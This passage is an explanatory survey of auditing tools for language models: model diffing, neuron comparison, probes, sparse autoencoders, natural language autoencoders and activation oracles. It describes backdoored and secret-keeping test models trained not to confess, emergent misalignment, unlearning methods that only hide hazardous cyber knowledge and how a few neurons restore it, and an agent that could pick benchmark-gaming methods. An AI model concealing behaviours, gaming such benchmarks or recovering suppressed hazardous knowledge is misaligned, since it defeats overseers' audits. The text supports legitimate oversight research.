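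An AI agent that fine-tunes a model competently may therefore erase these traces without meaning to. The A3 agent's mixture for Llama contained more than five ordinary examples for each one aimed at sycophancy, well above the ratio at which Minder's agent failed. The two experiments used different data and kinds of training, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, high detection rates on narrowly trained test models probably overstate what an inspector would achieve on a well-made update.

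### Comparing concepts instead of numbers

The average difference between the two models' activations is a single direction, which may combine several changes. Researchers can separate these changes by expressing the difference in terms of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If the same dictionary works for both models, researchers can list the concepts that have grown stronger or weaker.

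OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. OpenAI found a group of "misaligned persona" features that became more active in models trained this way. Steering towards one of these features increased the misbehaviour and steering away from it reduced it, so the feature helps cause the misbehaviour.

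*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partially replicates the result on small Llama and Qwen models. The researchers trained an SAE on each original model, fine-tuned the model on harmful data such as bad medical advice, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the same set of prompts. They then projected this difference onto the SAE's dictionary to see which features had strengthened. These included features for villains and for gaslighting.

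A dictionary learned only from the original model has an obvious weakness. If fine-tuning gave the model a new concept, the dictionary has no entry for it, and the change may show up as a confusing mixture of old concepts. A crosscoder deals with this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. It reads both sets of activations on the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths, α₁, α₂ and so on, from which it reconstructs each model separately:

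h_before ≈ α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + …
h_after ≈ α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

Feature 1 has the direction b₁ in the old model and a₁ in the new one. If b₁ and a₁ have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If b₁ is close to zero and a₁ is not, the feature appears to be new. An inspector can then read the texts that activate the new features and ignore the thousands of features that the models share.

Crosscoder training rewards economy, so it may shrink a concept's direction to zero for the old model even if that model had a weaker version of the concept, making the concept look new. Minder and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found methodological problems with crosscoders and proposed corrections. Crosscoders also learn their dictionary from a sample of text, so a feature that appears only with a rare trigger may be left out.

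### Keeping only the main change in the weights

Unlike a comparison of activations, the weight difference doesn't depend on choosing the right texts. ΔW contains every change that training made to the model's weights, including any that make it respond to a trigger no tester has thought of. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, uses a white-box method that tries to extract the important part of ΔW. As in the four-weight example, the method keeps only the dominant singular direction of the change to each matrix. An auditor can then add this reduced change to the old weights and question the resulting model, in which the planted behaviour should stand out from the other effects of training.

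The method was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, trained not to confess to them. It did substantially better than the previous best methods on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but little better than the baseline on those that had learned from transcripts of conversations showing the behaviour. So the behaviour was concentrated in one direction per matrix after training on documents, but apparently not after training on transcripts. An auditor of an unfamiliar model won't necessarily know which kind of training it received.

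The same paper describes a method that doesn't examine the model's internals. At each step of an answer, it compares the scores that the target and reference models give to each possible next word, and exaggerates the difference. Suppose the reference model gives a revealing word a probability of 0.01 per cent and the target model gives it 1 per cent. The word would almost never appear in normal conversation, but the hundredfold increase is easy to see when the two models are compared. This method performed as well as the white-box one. It also worked when the researchers used a model with a safety prompt, instead of the original model, as the reference.

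The paper calls this a black-box method, but it needs next-word probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box access. A company can provide these probabilities without handing over its weights. The result suggests that they may be nearly as useful to an auditor as the weights, at least for finding behaviours like these.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

Neurons are already part of a model, whereas features and singular directions require some processing before anyone can interpret them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Researchers disagree about whether neurons are readable enough for this, but Shone and Dunlap report in a companion article that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts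 at once.

In the part of a transformer that the study examined, a neuron has a fixed output vector w. When the neuron activates with strength a, it adds a × w to the running list of numbers that passes through the model. Fine-tuning can change how strongly the neuron responds to a given input, or what it adds when it does respond. With a′ and w′ for the values after training, the total change is

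a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first term on the right covers the change in the neuron's response, and the second covers the change in what it adds. For example, if training only makes a neuron for medical terms respond to more kinds of text, its old description still helps explain the new model.

Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to test models with backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger), emergent misalignment, or a trait acquired through subliminal learning. They looked for the neurons responsible for the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. A Claude agent or a simple search program interpreted neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatically written descriptions, and the J-lens, a tool that translates a neuron's output vector into words.

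They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text. OpenAI's persona features support this, since they came from features the model already had. Inspectors can therefore carry over much of what they know about a reference model. But a harmful change may add nothing that looks new. If a model becomes dangerous because ordinary neurons respond in the wrong situations, a search for unfamiliar parts would miss the change.

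Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons they selected helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore useful mainly because they need no additional training and no labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem won't have. The auditing result calls for caution because the emergent-misalignment and subliminal-learning models were narrowly trained, and Minder and colleagues found such models unusually easy to interpret.

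### Testing whether a model has really forgotten

Another part of the November 2026 study, on unlearning, is directly relevant to the engineer's first claim, that the intended change took place. Unlearning means training a model to forget something, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, while keeping its other abilities. A company might reasonably give this job to an AI agent, with a benchmark to measure success.

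The usual benchmark is WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help an attacker. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the unlearning appeared successful on the standard test, where accuracy fell towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and that the models' general performance held up.

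The researchers then rescored the same questions by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it to choose A, B, C or D. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. To choose the right letter, a model must recognise the right answer and match it to its label, and it can fail at the matching while still recognising the answer.

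This first piece of evidence came only from the models' outputs, and some right answers might simply sound more plausible than the wrong ones. Inspecting the neurons helps to address that concern, because it shows how the scores fell and what happens when someone reverses the change.

The unlearning methods that did best on the standard test resembled a backdoor in how they worked. Certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity than they had before unlearning, and stayed weak on other text. The extra activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. An earlier note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), had found something similar in RMU, which floods the model with "junk" when the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of what the model had apparently lost.

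With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the model instead seemed to calculate the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, training increased the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text by 3 to 50 times, and by hundreds of times under TAR. These methods therefore also damaged the model's handling of unrelated text.

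The most persuasive experiment restored a few neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Unlearning probably had not erased the facts, since a few dozen neurons are unlikely to have held them all.

The researchers found that two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's internal states in one consistent direction when it read cybersecurity questions. Removing only that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the count of 14, K-FADE and CUT models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten, and the count understates how often the knowledge survived.

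Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found similar evidence without examining the models' internals. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be worked out from those. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its original level. This shows that an attacker could recover the knowledge, and the neuron study adds an explanation of where it went.

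Infobae points out that the study used public models rather than Anthropic's commercial ones, and that it didn't measure whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack. A model that recognises the right answer among four may be unable to produce it without seeing the options. The business magazine Inc. Russia adds that the experiments don't prove that removing knowledge completely is impossible. Hiding knowledge may also be enough in some cases, such as a chatbot available only through a website, because its users can't restore neurons. It offers much less protection when a company publishes the weights.

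The ranking of the methods is perhaps the most worrying part for a company that uses AI agents to modify models. The methods that scored best on the standard test hid the knowledge behind a backdoor-like mechanism. An agent that tries hundreds of methods and keeps the one with the highest score would tend to choose one of these, even without intending to deceive anyone. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly erased the knowledge might do badly on current tests, because facts about cybersecurity are entangled with harmless ones and removing them would damage both. They suggest separating dangerous information from other knowledge as soon as training begins.

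### Comparing outputs instead

Methods that study models' internals need a fair comparison with a simpler method, such as giving both models the same prompts and asking a third model to describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used this simpler method on 1,000 real requests from chatbot users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

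In one experiment, a plain language model and a method based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did about equally well at comparing two models' written answers. The SAE method fed the answers to a separate "reader" model and looked for features that one set of answers activated more often than the other. The result shows that a plain language model is a strong competitor to SAEs for analysing text. It isn't evidence against white-box diffing, because neither method used the internals of the models being compared.

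Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new requests. They measured how often the described behaviour appeared in either answer, and how often the hypothesis then correctly identified the model. Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That hypothesis was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 requests (3.4 per cent). Only the language-model method detected that the average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. A general set of prompts can thus reveal an unexpected side effect if the set is large enough for rare behaviours to appear.

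The methods also found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, up from 0.7 per cent, and roughly doubled its use of mathematical notation. The language model described the increase in tables as a preference for organised information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Either description would help the engineer check the second claim, that nothing else important changed, but the language model's is easier to act on.

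Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They detected shorter answers, more factual errors and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. But the assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, so no method based only on answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

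How much white-box access adds therefore depends on the method it is compared with. Minder's agent did far better with activation differences than one that could only chat with the two models. In the workshop study, though, a method that used next-word probabilities did about as well as one that used the weights. The count of 14 unlearned models came from a better way of scoring outputs. An engineer with limited time should probably try output-based comparisons first, since they take less work, then use the internals to look for differences that never reach the output and to test explanations by changing the model.

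### The need for a reference model

Every method here uses a second model as a baseline, and the comparison becomes less informative as the two models grow further apart. After narrow fine-tuning, the change may be small and limited to one subject. Broad retraining on millions of varied examples will change thousands of things for good reasons, and a reviewer has to find any harmful change among them. The faint traces that Minder and colleagues found after chat training suggest that the simplest tools may reveal almost nothing after broad retraining.

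If a designing system builds a successor with a new architecture, subtraction no longer works, and neuron 500 in one model has no counterpart in the other. Researchers can still compare how the two models respond to the same text. Anthropic has extended crosscoders to models with different architectures, which it calls the "most challenging and general use case" of model diffing. A crosscoder can show that one model has a concept the other seems to lack, but it can't provide the complete list of changes that subtraction gives for a fine-tuned model.

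A comparison proves little if the designing system supplied both versions or could have altered the stored copy of the reference model. Even a comparison with a genuine reference model can't reveal a flaw that both versions share. An older version helps only if it predates the flaw, and if the flaw arose in pretraining, there may be no earlier version worth comparing. In that case, an inspector has to examine the target model on its own.

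## Reading a model's internal states

An inspector without a usable reference model can still run the target model on chosen texts, record its activations and try to translate them into a readable form. Suppose a user confidently tells the engineer's new chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot disagrees. The engineer wants to know whether the model internally represented the statement as false before it answered, or was only reacting to the user's tone. Several kinds of tool could help, but each can mislead in a different way.

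| Tool | What the engineer supplies | What comes back | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from statements labelled true or false | A probability that this statement is false | It has picked up some other difference between the two groups |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large sample of activations, without labels | A list of active features | The relevant feature is missing or has the wrong name |
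| Logit lens | One activation | A ranking of words | No single word expresses the concept |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short passages of text | False details appear among true ones |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | The question suggests the answer |

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for falsehood, the engineer collects several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones, runs the model on each, and records the activation h at one layer. The probe then calculates

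p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the estimated probability that the statement is false, w is a direction in the activations, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones. The target model's weights don't change. If w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, an activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p = σ(2), or about 0.88.

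An even simpler way to find a direction is to average a model's activations. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary AI with three neurons. A researcher has it read about cats in many contexts and averages the activations, which come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction. In practice, researchers usually subtract the average for texts without cats to cancel out whatever the two sets of texts share.

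A probe can only find a property that someone has thought of and labelled. It can therefore help test the engineer's first claim, that the chatbot corrects false statements because they are false, but it is little use for finding an unknown hidden behaviour, because nobody has any examples to label. The labels also record whether a statement is false, which may differ from whether the model treats it as false. If the model treats a popular misconception as true, a probe that classifies the statement as true may be detecting the model's internal state correctly and still be marked wrong.

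Probes are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. If the false statements in the training set also tend to be more surprising, the probe may learn to detect surprise. It will then do well on test questions from the same collection but badly on a true but surprising statement. The probability doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar, because it depends on how far the activation lies along w, not on how closely it resembles the training examples. With the same w and b, an activation of (4, 0) gives 7.5 and a probability above 0.999, even if nothing like it appeared in training. The engineer should therefore test a probe on kinds of statement that its training set left out.

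A probe is even weaker evidence if the designing system used a similar direction in training, as the best sycophancy method in the August experiment did. The probe might then show an improvement even if the model had not become less sycophantic in any other way.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features without labels, from a large sample of activations. One part of the network turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and the other turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

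f = ReLU(Eh + e), ĥ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either active or absent. The columns of D are the directions in the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises two quantities at once:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can reproduce it with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can reproduce it alone with a strength of 2. Both descriptions are accurate, but the one that uses only the third feature has a smaller penalty, so training favours it.

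The same penalty can hide weak concepts from an inspector. Let λ be 0.1, and suppose a concept is present with a strength of only 0.04. Including it adds 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the reconstruction error, so training favours leaving it out. Concepts that are rare in the sample are also more likely to be left out, because the dictionary has limited room and including common concepts reduces the average error more.

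The features have no names when training ends, so a person or another language model reads the passages that most strongly activate each feature and writes a label for it. These labels are not always reliable. According to the Astral Codex Ten guide, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams mapping the same AI also found different features.

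A good score for the SAE doesn't show that its features are real, either. Researchers have trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and some widely used summary scores did not reliably distinguish these SAEs from ones trained on real models. Anyone who relies on such a score should at least know what an SAE trained on a random model would get.

SAEs have also disappointed in practical use. The guide reports that using them for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that classifiers built on SAE features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave SAEs a lower priority. These results count against using SAEs when the inspector has labels, because a probe then works better and takes less compute.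 They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to search for problems that nobody has labelled. OpenAI, for instance, found its "misaligned persona" features with SAEs.

Other groups have kept working on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new version that uses averages over a turn of conversation. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, lists SAEs for recent public models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. An inspector might reasonably use an SAE to find a suspicious concept and then train a probe to measure it.

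### Translating activations into single words

The last step in a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

scores = Uh

If "myth" and "false" score highly while the chatbot is still processing the text about the Great Wall, the engineer has some evidence that the chatbot registered the error. The calculation takes almost no time and needs no training. But a middle layer may not store information in the form that U requires, so the top-ranked words can be meaningless. Some versions add a trained correction for each layer. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced another word-level tool, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used.

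All these tools have a fixed vocabulary. For example, a model might represent that the user is a teacher testing whether it will repeat a common error. The logit lens could at best return "teacher", "test" and "error", and the engineer would have to guess how those words relate.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed vocabulary with ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

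Take the activation h at the end of the user's remark about the Great Wall. The researchers use a middle-to-late layer and scale every activation to a length of 1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with h inserted in place of one token. It might write a text z such as "popular misconception about space; a polite correction is likely to follow". The reconstructor receives z but neither h nor the conversation, and produces its best guess, ĥ. Training tries to make the guess accurate:

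h → verbaliser → z → reconstructor → ĥ, minimising the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, with the text as its input and h as the correct output. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, explains why the verbaliser is trained indirectly. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't grade an explanation directly, but they can measure how accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it.

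To report the quality of the reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the text is no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. If the average error is 0.08 and always guessing the mean would give an error of 0.4, the FVE is 0.8. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

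#### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false text

The objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code that conveys information through, for example, the choice of punctuation. Without any preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by fine-tuning both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. They accept that this introduces unknown biases, since the verbaliser starts by copying one model's guesses about another.

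The researchers tested for a private code by paraphrasing the finished explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the wording had carried hidden information, but they reduced the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, although the researchers think enough further training would probably produce one.

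A false statement can also survive training. Suppose the model is reading about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the explanation names a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean royal history, so it may improve ĥ. A sentence unrelated to the passage may survive because the reconstructor has learned to ignore it.

The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Given signs of a misconception about space, it could add that the chatbot knows the claim is false, because chatbots usually do. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction from the text also misses 30 per cent of the activation's variance, which could include signs of a hidden behaviour.

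#### How the explanations performed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five situations where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation gives clues to it. The explanations became more informative during training, though not always by much. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers point out that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tests. So the results show that training on reconstruction improves the explanations, but they don't show that NLAs reveal anything a reader of the conversation would miss.

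Editing an explanation provides a stronger test. When Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its NLA suggested that it was already planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference to steer the model:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original, h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

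The number α sets the strength of the steering. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended its lines with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some lines made little sense.

That edit might have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely in general. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that contained no number for the model to copy. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction did, so the explanation had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the researchers could not reproduce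 the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service, and small changes to the prompt altered it.

Some of the most useful explanations concern beliefs that nobody can check, such as whether a model thinks it is being tested. The researchers could only make that belief more or less likely, by steering the model or making a test more realistic, and see whether the NLA's readings moved in the expected direction, which they generally did. The readings can therefore help compare two situations, but a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a test.

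#### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain plainly false claims about the text, which the researchers call confabulation. To study it, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extract checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the original passages. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a real source that the passage never mentioned.

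The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from an explanation also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This difference was clear on average but too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so a higher FVE is no reason to trust the details more. These checks also cover only claims about the text the model was reading. Inspectors most want claims about what the model intends or believes, which can't be checked against that text. It seems reasonable to apply the same rules to those claims, giving more weight to repeated themes than to a striking detail, but the experiments don't show that the rules work for them.

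NLAs take much more compute to run than probes or SAEs, which limits how much an inspector can read with them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain one activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript of more than about ten thousand. An inspector who samples only a few tokens may miss the important ones. NLAs may also be unable to express some information in words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

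An NLA for a suspect model is built from copies of that model. The researchers speculate, plausibly, that it may still report honestly when the target model would not, because the verbaliser is rewarded for describing the activation fully. An NLA trained on one version of a model also seems to work on other versions, though the researchers did not study this carefully. If it does, an inspector could build the NLA from an older version and use it to read the new one.

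### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a particular question about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this on about a million examples of three kinds:

- The target model reads a text with a known property, such as a film review, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question about it from the activations.
- The target model has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's manner.
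- The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply examples of this kind, so nobody has to label them.

The oracle receives a prompt with the layer number, some placeholder tokens and the question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h:

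h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The division gives v the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, v becomes five times as long before the addition. This lets the same oracle accept activations of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations. Training on powerful graphics processors took 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and 90 for a 70-billion-weight Llama.

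Oracles learn from questions with known answers, whereas NLAs learn from how accurately they reconstruct their input. An inspector can therefore ask an oracle directly whether the chatbot represents the user's statement as false, rather than hoping that an NLA's description will mention it. But researchers can supply answers only for fairly simple properties, so an oracle must generalise well beyond its training to answer correctly about a hidden intention.

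Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle trained on activations only from the original model can sometimes identify what a fine-tuned version conceals. In one test, 20 fine-tuned Gemma models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. In another, fine-tuned Llama models followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. A company could in principle train an oracle once and use it to check many later updates.

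An oracle that names the secret word one time in five can give an inspector reason to suspect a secret, but its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers also wrote two questions for each test and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. An inspector who didn't know the behaviour in advance couldn't make that choice. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box methods on only two of the three secret-keeping tests. The best black-box method had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

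#### Answering from the text instead of the model

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the target model's input from the activations, then answer from what it learned in training. In the Great Wall example, it could recover the user's statement, recognise it as a well-known myth and answer that the chatbot considers it false. The answer would look like evidence about the chatbot, but the engineer could have got it by showing the statement to any competent language model. The secret-word test is more convincing than most because the word never appears in the prompt.

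The same paper finds faults in the standard training data and proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, a stronger injected signal, and text that the target model wrote. It describes these as partial fixes and predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better training task that needs no labels.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found further problems when they turned their verbalisers into oracles. Rewording a question slightly could change the score by 10 percentage points in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on getting past electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles with a simple method on a narrow set of questions, so better oracles may make fewer such errors. But they also give a more general reason to prefer unprompted descriptions, which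 is that a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer that the oracle can then make up reasons for. An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked had no such hint. An inspector using an oracle should therefore also ask about things known to be absent and check how often it answers yes.

### The dispute over neurons

Except for the logit lens, each of these tools must be trained separately, so an error may come from the tool instead of the target model. Reading neurons directly would avoid this problem, but for years most researchers thought it impractical. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

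*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explored the idea that such mixtures arise because a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. The Astral Codex Ten guide gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Anyone looking at neuron 1 alone would see an odd mixture of cats and chairs. Ten neurons would provide 45 such pairs. But a cat on a chair activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, which looks like bread as well, so the scheme works best for concepts that seldom occur together.

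On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that the field had misread much of this evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He had helped make it famous as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

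Cammarata also reports results for language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives figures from his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large public model. He counts "poles" rather than whole neurons, apparently because a neuron's positive and negative responses can mean different things. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, roughly 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons.

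With a sample of 500, the sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent. But the tools changed between the two counts, and the standard for understanding a neuron may have changed too. Comparing 1.7 per cent with the 90 per cent for Qwen would be even less fair, because the two figures come from different models.

Whether a neuron has one job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a process of "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's role spreads to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, and Cammarata may be right that the network treats the cases as similar. But an inspector who had labelled the neuron "the letters iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". A fairer test for verification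 would be whether someone can predict the neuron's response to new text from its label.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Goodfire had not yet published the technical paper detailing the language-model experiments when the essay appeared, so outside researchers could not fully check the percentages.

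Two other findings give Cammarata some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a researcher tracing how a transformer reached an answer needs no more neurons from its MLP layers than SAE features to explain it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neither result shows that each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron might take part in few calculations and still do something different in each.

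The basic terms of the dispute cover several separate questions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that neurons can have mixed meanings even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts, one in the direction (0.7, 0.7) and the other in the direction (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum comment, separates the question of whether one neuron does several things from whether one concept uses several neurons. Cammarata's percentages concern only the first question. Even if every neuron did only one thing, a concept such as deception could still be spread over hundreds of them.

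This matters most when searching for hidden behaviour. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. An inspector could label both neurons correctly and see nothing wrong. A million neurons form about 500 billion possible pairs, and a harmful behaviour might depend on a much larger group.

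The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent could also matter, because a behaviour that someone wanted to hide might fit within it. In a model with a million neurons and two million poles, that share would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Shone and Dunlap brought back some supposedly forgotten answers by restoring only a few dozen neurons.

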